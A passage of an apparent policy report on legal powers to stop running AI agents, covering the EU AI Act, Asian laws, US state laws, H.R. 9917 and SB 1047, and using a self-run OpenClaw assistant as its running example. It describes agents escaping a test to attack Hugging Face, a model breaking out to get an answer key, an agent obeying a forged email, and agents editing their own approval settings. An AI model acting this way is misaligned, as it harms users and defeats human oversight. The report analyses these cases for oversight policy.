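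Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Once the postponed rules apply, the programmer would have to make sure her hiring agent had a working stop procedure, regardless of what OpenClaw supplied.

The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would have to help the new provider comply. Under the July amendments, this help includes technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It does not include help during an emergency. The original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

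Perez concludes that the duty to act can move to a party less able to stop the system. This is most worrying when a company repurposes an agent that somebody else hosts, because the company becomes the new provider but may depend on a host with no matching duty to stop the agent. The programmer is better able to stop the system because the scaffold is on her own server.

The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the firms that supply its models, tools and services. It must cover the information and technical access needed for compliance, but need not cover what each firm will do when the system must stop. The amended Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models. The programmer would therefore need an agreement with her model provider but not with OpenClaw's maintainers. The exemption is reasonable for stopping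 duties, because the maintainers could not promise to halt her copy.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would also help in an emergency by showing where actions might still be queued. The paper concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

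### What EU authorities can do now

Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest power over the model behind an agent. The Commission can ask a company to limit how widely it offers its general-purpose model, take the model off the market or recall it. The request is effectively an order, because a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

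Providers can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did in June under the US export-control directive. But Article 93 governs whether a model is on the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping one customer's agent, which could switch to another model. Using Article 93 makes more sense when the model itself is dangerous.

An agent and its model may have different supervisors. The Commission's AI Office supervises most agents whose model and software come from the same company, as with OpenAI's Dots. National authorities supervise most others, including the programmer's, although the Commission remains responsible for the model underneath. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, though the wait may be acceptable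 for a defective product.

People outside these institutions have even less influence. Someone in the EU who lost a booking to an agent, as the stranger at the Australian gym did, could complain to a national authority under Article 85 about a breach of the Act, but the authority would only have to take the complaint into account. That person may be the first to know that something has gone wrong, but cannot trigger a stop.

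### Vietnam, Korea and China

Vietnam and Korea already have provisions that can reach a running system. China's rules act on the service that people use.

| Law | What triggers a stop | Who can order it | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | A serious incident | The competent state agency, when necessary | Developers and providers, even without an order |
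| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | A developer, user or service provider who receives the request |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Refusal to correct violations, or a serious case | The relevant regulators | The service provider |
| China, measures on human-like AI services of 2026 | A major security threat, or refusal to correct violations | Regulators in the second case | The service provider, without an order in the first case |

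Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the national law that assigns stopping duties most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to fix it. This division works for an agent that a company hosts, but it is nearly backwards for a scaffold that users run themselves. The programmer can suspend her copy of OpenClaw and its developers cannot, yet her stated duties are to record, report and cooperate. The state agency might be able to fill this gap, because the English translation of Article 12 does not limit whom the agency can order to suspend a system.

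Vietnam's law also creates a temporary power over systems that were already running when it took effect. Their owners have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. In the meantime, the authority can have a system suspended or shut down if it decides the system risks serious harm, even before an incident happens.

Korea's provision dates from 2020 and covers people who use the technology as well as those who develop it. An agency could therefore send its request directly to the programmer, who would have to comply unless she had good cause not to. This places the duty on the person with control, but only in narrow circumstances, such as a threat to someone's life. A stolen mailbox or a $900 transfer would not qualify.

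The recipient may also have no emergency shutdown to activate, because the Korean science minister can recommend that developers build one but cannot require it under this provision. Perez doubts that the system would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the central government with no dedicated body to use it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. The newer law also funds research into how to make the older law's emergency shutdown work.

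China designed its rules mainly to control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. The 2026 measures, in force since July, require a provider facing a major security threat to limit its service's functions or stop it entirely, and to store the relevant records. Perez found no other binding instrument with even a partial rule on what to preserve when a system stops.

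Suspending a service would stop an agent that a company hosts, but not a self-run copy of OpenClaw that can switch to a local model.

### Reports, audits and licences in the United States

No American law written for AI gives an authority the power to stop a running system. California and New York instead require large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

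California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report one to an office in the Department of Financial Services. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

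Neither law specifies what the recipient must do with a report or gives it the power to halt the model. A report could still help, because the police or another agency may have powers under other laws. But the duty to report falls on the model's developer. If the programmer's assistant harmed someone through an ordinary mistake, neither she nor OpenClaw's maintainers would have to report it under these laws.

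The definition of a deceptive model also excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, but OpenAI had not designed the test to make them escape. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the exclusion would cover similar deception in a future test.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and do not depend on an incident. If auditors examine shutdown controls, they could discover before the need arises that a developer has no quick way to suspend a single customer, but they would not examine the programmer's server.

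California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to a stopping duty, although its purpose is to label AI-generated content. It requires certain providers to ensure their systems can mark content as AI-made. If a provider learns that a company licensing its system has removed this capability, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, though everyone else can keep using it. The state attorney general or a local government lawyer can ask a court to enforce the licensee's duty to stop.

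This rule passes a duty down the supply chain from the provider, which must act on what it has discovered, to the licensee, which must stop the copy it controls. Lawmakers could use the same structure for agents, with a much shorter deadline than 96 hours. It would still work poorly for OpenClaw, because the maintainers usually do not know who is running their code.

Courts can also hold a developer responsible after the harm is done. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The attack had ended four months earlier, so the suit came too late to stop those agents, but it may push developers to take more care.

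## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's SB 1047, tested on a self-run agent

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to stop a running system, a power that no American AI law now provides. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the official version may differ slightly.

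The bill would work fairly well against an agent that one company runs entirely, but it would apply only to the model provider in the case of the programmer's assistant.

### Progress in Congress

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to chair their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and he wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

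John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has a rival bill in the Senate with a different design. His AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley also have AI bills, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no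 timetable for a vote on any of the three.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own obligations in those areas. Lieu's bill leaves state AI laws in place, so a company might have to report one incident separately to New York, California and DHS.

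### Who the bill covers

A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. And it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. An AI system is a covered technology if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

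| Party | Operates the model, or a system containing it | Offers it to others | $500 million in revenue from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, counting all their large models |
| The programmer | Yes, because her assistant contains it | No | No |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | No | No | No |
| The programmer's server host | Probably not | No | No |
| A large company selling an agent built on Claude | Yes | Yes | If sales are high enough |

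The bill also exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This exemption would not apply to the programmer because she works for paying clients, but she is far below the revenue threshold anyway.

The revenue test is seriously ambiguous because it counts revenue from "such technology", which could mean all of a company's large models together or each one separately. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so Fable earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts separately, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable in 2026, the year the government decided it was dangerous enough to restrict. By the time Fable had a full year of sales, a newer model would probably have replaced it, again with no revenue from the previous year. Counting all the models together makes more sense, and Congress could require this by adding a few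 words.

Within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, DHS would have to update the definitions of covered entities and technologies, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI's national-security capabilities, and how companies provide access to their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A future rule could therefore include smaller providers, or publishers of models that anyone can download, but it could not give those publishers control over copies on other people's computers.

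### Four required capabilities

DHS would have to require every covered company to be able to:

- stop inference of its covered technology;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or DHS identifies as a risk; and
- shut the technology down.

Suspending one account is the most useful of these against a single agent, and the company must be able to do it even when the only risk is a breach of its terms of service.

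All four capabilities concern access to the model. An order to "terminate user access" would stop the programmer from using Claude but wouldn't revoke her agent's access to her mailbox. The bill doesn't mention clearing an agent's queue or revoking the tokens it holds for other services. The omission matters most for hosted agents like OpenAI's Dots, because the provider stores those tokens and could easily be required to give them up.

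*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release, describes a requirement to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. Under the bill's text, however, DHS would only have to consider requiring throttling. The text lists it among graduated measures that also include restricting one of the model's capabilities, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Model providers already throttle their customers for commercial reasons, so a firm requirement would cost them little.

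The bill would give DHS 90 days to write the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to comply three months before the standards were available. The standards could still help people the bill does not cover. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers could adopt a standard for a local stop command that also ends background programs and scheduled tasks.

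### Incidents large and small

DHS could order a stop only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

| Covered incident | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with it | None |
| Unintended conduct that causes deaths or economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million |
| Concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
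| A "loss-of-control scenario" | None |

In a loss-of-control scenario, the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. When the programmer's assistant acts on the forged email and sends a stranger $900, it is arguably pursuing the stranger's goal. On a literal reading this is a loss of control, and if her provider learned of it, the provider would have 15 days to report it to DHS. If thousands of agents acted on similar emails, CISA would receive thousands of reports of petty fraud and might miss a report of a serious incident.

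The advantage of the low threshold is that DHS could act before anyone was hurt. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that alters its safety restrictions without authorisation, which would cover an OpenClaw agent that edited its own approval settings. The bill would be better if it kept the low threshold for tampering with safeguards but set a minimum level of harm for ordinary mistakes.

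Fifteen days is also a long time for software to keep running. At 12 requests a minute, the programmer's assistant would make 259,200 requests before the report was due. DHS could ask for a short early warning first and a fuller report later, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does.

### What happens after an order

Before issuing an order, DHS would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The ordered action would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data a system produces about its own operation), notify affected operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order.

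DHS would have to check this for itself, through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. The EU's AI Act has no such step when a deployer suspends a high-risk system. But DHS would check only whether the provider had obeyed, so the provider could pass while the programmer's server was still forwarding her mail.

The duty to preserve records starts too late. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March, the provider notices on 10 March and reports it on 25 March, and DHS issues its order on 2 April. The provider may have deleted the original prompts two days earlier under a 30-day retention rule, or may never have stored them if the customer had zero data retention. Preservation should start when the provider learns of the incident. Even then, it would not cover the log on the programmer's server, which has the only record of what she approved.

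Notifying an honest operator would help a great deal, because she could log in and kill the script. Notifying a criminal would give him a chance to move the agent elsewhere. The bill has no exception for suspects beyond the words "to the extent practicable".

The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The programmer could do neither. If DHS identified her account by mistake, she would depend on her provider to appeal for her, and the provider might decide that one customer wasn't worth the trouble. The bill also sets no end date for an order and no procedure for restoring a service in stages, which is how Anthropic restored Fable.

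Penalties can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company would owe $500 million, equal to the revenue threshold, after 25 days. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is sensible for a faulty report, but the bill doesn't exclude emergency orders from it, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed could argue that it had a month to repair the mechanism.

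### One agent in four arrangements

Suppose the programmer's assistant has rewritten its approval settings, started a script that forwards her clients' mail, and scheduled a bank transfer for Friday. DHS decides this is a covered incident and wants the agent stopped.

| How the agent runs | Whom an order reaches | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw on the programmer's server, with Claude | Anthropic | New output from Claude | The script, the scaffold and Friday's transfer |
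| The same, after failover to an OpenAI model | Anthropic; OpenAI only with a further order | Each provider's output, once it receives an order | The whole agent until OpenAI acts, then the same as above |
| OpenClaw with a downloaded model on her own computer | Nobody with control of the agent | Nothing | The whole agent |
| An agent that OpenAI hosts | OpenAI | The model, the scaffold and any queue on OpenAI's servers | Friday's transfer, and anything the agent has started elsewhere |

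With Claude alone, the order might still do much of what DHS wants. The assistant could no longer plan anything new, and Anthropic would have to tell the programmer, who could clear up the rest if she was awake. DHS could not order her to do so, because she is not a covered entity. It also could not use the bill to make her bank hold Friday's transfer, although the bank could do that more easily than anyone.

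Failover also creates a legal problem. DHS may give orders only to the covered entity "at issue" in an incident. The incident happened while the assistant was using Claude, and OpenAI's model may not have caused one yet. The bill would require OpenAI to be able to suspend a user whom DHS had identified as a risk, but it does not clearly require OpenAI to do so unless an incident has involved OpenAI's own technology. Anthropic would have no duty to warn OpenAI and usually couldn't tell which provider the agent had switched to. If the fallback provider earned less than $500 million from its models, DHS would have no power over it.

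A small amendment could close part of this gap. After an incident, DHS could send other covered providers distinctive text from the agent's prompts, and they would have to check for it and suspend a matching account. OpenClaw passes the conversation so far to the fallback model, so the new provider would often receive the same text.

An amendment of that kind would not help if the assistant used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The publisher might be a covered entity because it also sells access to the model online, and DHS could order it to close that service, but the programmer's copy would keep running. Some open-weight models may also cost less than $100 million to develop, which would put them outside the bill. Lieu seems to be thinking of closed models. In an interview quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*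 (2026), he attributed the urgency to "advanced closed-weight models", which companies keep on servers they control.

The bill is a much better fit for an agent that OpenAI hosts. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI kill switches with the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. The comparison works when one company runs the whole process, as a plant's owner does, but it works poorly for the programmer's assistant, because shutting off one part leaves most of the system under other people's control.

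### Which developer, and which operator?

The bill never defines "developer" or "operator", though several of its definitions depend on those terms. For the programmer's assistant, the developer could be Anthropic, which trained the model, or the maintainers, who wrote the scaffold. The operator could be the programmer, who runs the agent, or Anthropic, which runs the model.

The bill covers conduct that is "unintended by a developer or operator", which a court could read in two ways when the developer and operator intend different things. Suppose a criminal uses an OpenClaw agent to deliberately cause $100 million of damage, which Anthropic did not intend. If it is enough that one of them did not intend the damage, DHS can order Anthropic to cut off the account. If the damage must be unintended by both, it is not a covered incident under that heading, because the criminal intended it.

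Under the wider reading, ordinary spam would be a loss of control. If the programmer used her assistant to send advertisements that her provider's terms forbid, the assistant would be pursuing a goal that she intended but the provider did not. Congress could avoid the problems with both readings by naming the model provider, the scaffold's maintainers and the agent's operator separately, and by explicitly covering deliberate misuse only above a certain level of harm.

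Companies that build products on other companies' models would face a different problem. Suppose a large software company sells a bookkeeping agent based on Claude and earns $600 million a year from it. The company meets all three tests, so it would have to be able to stop inference by its covered technology. It can stop its agent from sending prompts, but it can't stop the model on Anthropic's servers, and it has no weights to preserve. It might argue that Claude is not *its* technology. That would excuse it from an impossible duty, but perhaps also from useful ones, such as halting the scaffold and clearing the queue. The law should require the company to stop the parts it runs and to pass the order on to Anthropic when the model itself must stop.

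### Suspending a "use pattern"

A use pattern could be almost anything that requests have in common. If a few copies of OpenClaw misbehaved, DHS might tell Anthropic to suspend all requests that contain OpenClaw's standard instructions, which would cut off every operator with an unmodified copy. Operators who had edited the instructions would be unaffected, and those with a fallback model from another provider could keep running, at least until that provider received the same order.

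The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also affected far more people than it named. An order against a scaffold would be easier for Anthropic to carry out, but it would still block people who had done nothing wrong.

A narrow pattern could be very useful, though. If the same forged email had reached 5,000 agents, Anthropic could search for its exact wording and refuse only the requests that contained it, so the agents could carry on with their other work. The bill should require DHS to choose the narrowest pattern that would deal with the incident and to estimate beforehand how many accounts it would affect.

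### The sponsors' case and its critics

Lieu and Moran argue that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervention. They also say that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models. The second argument is stronger, because Anthropic showed in June that it could already withdraw a model within hours, while the government lacked a suitable legal procedure. Alan Rozenshtein made a similar point about the June order in Lawfare, arguing that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

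H.R. 9917 would provide much of that framework, with a named authority, a proportionality test, a report to Congress and a route to court. Its supporters also see a commercial benefit. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares control systems to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers who have them to win more customers.

But the bill might not have covered either incident its sponsors cite. In June, researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. That is not obviously sabotage, concealment or a loss of control, and it had not caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. DHS might have had no basis for an order, and Commerce could have ended up using the export law again.

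OpenAI would have two objections to an order over the July attack on Hugging Face, both based on limits in the bill that Broadband Breakfast points out. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests. The bill also covers systems offered to third parties, while the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released. Neither objection is certain to succeed. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs, so DHS could argue that the break-in happened outside the test. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell. Development cost alone can make a model a covered technology, so an unreleased model might count if OpenAI qualified through its other models.

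The bill's main definition of loss of control may also be too narrow. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) describes a model that broke out of its test environment to get the answer key. On that account, the model was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, passing the test, but by unauthorised means. The bill's examples would help DHS here, since they include subverting a monitoring mechanism, but the main definition should cover unauthorised means as well as unintended goals. The exclusion for testing should also apply only inside the test environment. Researchers could then still provoke bad behaviour safely, while an agent that reached another company's computers would trigger a report.

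Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that current kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clear enough that DHS decides, so the objection has more force on the other two points. An order to shut down a "technology" could mean one hosted agent, one model or every product built on it, and the incidents that could justify an order range from a $900 fraud to a disaster that kills ten people.

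Kennedy's bill differs on who decides. A company usually knows more about its model than DHS does and can act sooner, which is a good reason to require the company to have the switch. But Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about whether Fable was dangerous, and a company whose revenue depends on a model will find it hard to judge its danger fairly. Leaving every decision to companies would also do nothing about one that refuses to act. DHS should have to show its evidence, but it needs the power to overrule the company.

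The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) rejects the idea altogether, arguing that a kill switch would cause the kind of disaster its supporters fear. The bill does tell DHS to consider whether a shutdown measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when DHS writes its general rules. When DHS issues an order, it has to weigh the nature and immediacy of the incident, but not the damage the order itself might do. The bill should require DHS to consider that risk at both stages.

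### What SB 1047 would have required

California came close to adopting a shutdown duty two years earlier. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) describes the bill as one that would have held large companies liable for harm caused by their technology. SB 1047 also specified who would have to be able to shut down which systems.

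Before a developer began training a covered model, SB 1047 would have required it to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. The duty therefore did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which is the right limit because a developer has no control over them. H.R. 9917 does not state this limit explicitly. It refers to a technology "of" the covered entity, which probably leads to the same result, but a publisher of open weights would have good reason to ask for clearer wording.

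| | SB 1047 | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty starts | Before training | After large commercial sales |
| Smallest required stop | Everything the developer controls | One account or user |
| Downloaded copies | Excluded | Not addressed directly |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Covered, for very large customers | Not covered as such |
| Who decides to stop | The developer, or a court | The company, or DHS |

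SB 1047's duties started before training, so they could have covered a model like the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. H.R. 9917 is better suited to ordinary agents, because a developer could have met SB 1047's shutdown requirement with a single switch that cut off all its customers, which is far more than is needed to stop one faulty assistant.

SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records. The operator would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

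These rules would not have applied to the company that rents the programmer her small server, and extending them to it would have achieved little. They would have mattered if an organisation were running a stolen model on thousands of rented chips and the model's developer could no longer stop it. The cluster's operator could still stop the model, and would easily notice a customer of that size. Under H.R. 9917, DHS would have nobody it could order to stop the model, unless the operator qualified as a covered entity for another reason and its own technology was at issue.

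Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917's $100 million threshold, since a small model can forward someone's mail as well as a large one. But lowering the threshold would not help the publisher stop the programmer's local copy, so the law would cover more companies without giving most of them any useful control.

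### Which duties are in the right hands

H.R. 9917's duties do unevenly well on the three-part test for placing a duty:

| Duty | Control and information | Effect on unrelated users | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | The provider has control, and sees the prompts or learns of the risk from DHS | Little or none | Revoke the stored credentials of hosted agents too |
| Suspend a use pattern | The provider has control, but may misidentify the pattern | Potentially very large | Require the narrowest workable pattern |
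| Shut down a whole model | The provider has control | Stops every customer | Reserve it for faults in the model itself |
| Stop inference of a resold model | The reseller lacks control | Not applicable | Make the reseller stop its own product and notify the provider |
| Report an incident | The provider sees its model's output, but often not the harm | None | Require an early warning, and a minimum harm for mistakes |
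| Preserve records | The provider has its own records, but not the scaffold's | None, though some records contain private data | Start when the company learns of the incident |

The bill rightly leaves OpenClaw's maintainers out of its stopping duties, because they can't halt anyone's copy. Sparing the programmer from fines designed for companies with $500 million in revenue is also reasonable. Leaving out mail and payment companies is harder to justify. Large ones already suspend accounts, and a duty to act on a well-founded notice from DHS would let them hold Friday's transfer, which Anthropic cannot do.

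In a software supply chain, whoever finds a flaw also tells the people who can fix it. Under H.R. 9917, incident reports would go to DHS, and any nonpublic information in them would be exempt from public-records laws. The exemption protects details an attacker could use, but the bill does not require DHS to share anything with the maintainers of an affected scaffold. If Anthropic reported that a forged email was making OpenClaw agents rewrite their approval settings, the maintainers might learn of it only from their own users. With a private warning, they could move the settings file out of the agent's reach in the next release and tell operators to update before the details became public.

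## What past stops show, what they cost, and proposals for sharing the duty

Lawmakers have written kill-switch bills with little evidence about what has stopped harmful AI systems. Perez looked for such evidence in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit group's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses.

### What stopped 241 AI systems

The May 2026 copy of the database held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified all of the other 1,400 under those fixed rules. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez fixed the procedure for settling disagreements between the models before applying it to the full set, but after looking at a preview of 200 incidents. He dropped 187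 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, patch or lawsuit did not count as a stop, nor did withdrawing a product after the harm was complete.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Private organisations halted 76 systems by their own decision, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day. Government agencies halted 58, courts 41, and platforms or infrastructure companies 34. Technical cut-offs built into the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

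The models classified no incident as one where a stop was impossible in principle. In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was possible but not available to anyone. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. For example, American courts used the COMPAS program to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was set up to review and suspend it.

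For agentic systems the pattern reverses. A stop was possible but absent in 35 agentic incidents, and the missing element was technical in 30 of them. However, Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agents, and the 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, one other system and only six software agents. A car that cannot recognise a lorry in its path needs better technology to stop in time, but the programmer's assistant already has a stop command, and several companies can cut off parts of its work. The figure of 30 out of 35 is therefore poor evidence about what the assistant lacks. The breakdown was also exploratory, because Perez had not registered a hypothesis about it in advance.

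### Stops that nobody used

Perez's figures also imply that when an agentic system was not stopped, more often than not someone could have stopped it. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 38 ended in a stop and 82 did not. No stop was available in 35 of those 82, which leaves 47 in which someone could have stopped the system but did not. The true number may be lower than 47, because Perez put many borderline cases in this group by default.

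People can fail to use even a simple stop button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. The man died ten days later. An agent's mistakes are much harder to see than a trapped person, so legally requiring a stop control will achieve little unless someone is also required to respond to warnings.

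### How far to trust the figures

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, especially since "no stop" was so often the answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The study's kappa was 0.46 for the type of stop and 0.32 for feasibility. For feasibility, chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement, so the observed 60% is a modest improvement. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

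The finding that legal authority is usually missing depends heavily on one rule. Deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms always counted as a legal gap, because victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical would be an extreme reclassification, but it would reduce the legal share from 80% to about 41%. The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop at all is more robust. Among the 677 incidents that the two models classified identically, that share was 83%.

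Neither figure is a rate for AI in general. The database probably misses many successful stops, because prevented harm rarely makes the news. Its median incident also dates from 2024, before many people ran agents like OpenClaw.

### What a stop can cost

A stop interrupts useful work as well as harmful work. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses' daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. The programmer's plan could be just a list of the bills that cannot wait and a way to pay them by hand.

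The obvious way for many businesses to prepare is to set up failover to another provider's model. This makes sense when a government withdraws a model, as happened with Fable, because the businesses using it have done nothing wrong. It is dangerous when the provider has suspended a particular agent for causing harm. OpenClaw may receive only a rejected-key error in either case. Providers could return a distinct "safety suspension" error, and scaffolds could respond by halting and alerting the operator. A malicious operator could remove this feature, but it would keep honest operators from accidentally undoing a suspension.

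Hospitals, banks and utilities cannot suspend service until a stopped model is restored, so Perez proposes requiring them to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. Existing continuity rules cover emergencies and recovery, but he found none that requires this. The authority that orders stops would also need a fallback, in case it depends on the system it wants to shut down.

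An attacker could also fake a stop order to disable a useful agent, such as one that watches a company's accounts for fraud. Perez argues that whoever receives an order should verify who sent it and whether the sender has the authority to demand that action. For instance, an order might really come from a local police officer, but the officer might not have the authority to shut down a company's payment system.

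Governments can misuse genuine authority as well. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically used against foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. A government could also use a stop order to retaliate, and users would lose the service before a court could hear the case. If an opposition party relied on agents in the last week of an election campaign, even a two-day stop could do lasting damage.

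Written reasons, a short expiry date and a fast appeal would reduce this danger. Users should also be able to appeal, which H.R. 9917 does not allow.

### A safe state for an agent

A stop can also leave a job half done. The EU's AI Act uses the term "safe state" but does not define it. For an agent, a reasonable definition would be that no new action can start, every action already begun has been completed, undone or listed as unresolved, and the records are preserved.

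A stop might arrive while the programmer's assistant is paying a $40 hosting bill. If the scaffold has not sent the payment request, it can discard it. If it has sent the request but received no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. A wrong guess could leave the bill unpaid or lead the agent to pay twice when it resumes, so the scaffold should mark the payment as unknown and check with the payment company before trying again. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request, so that repeating a request with the same reference moves the money only once.

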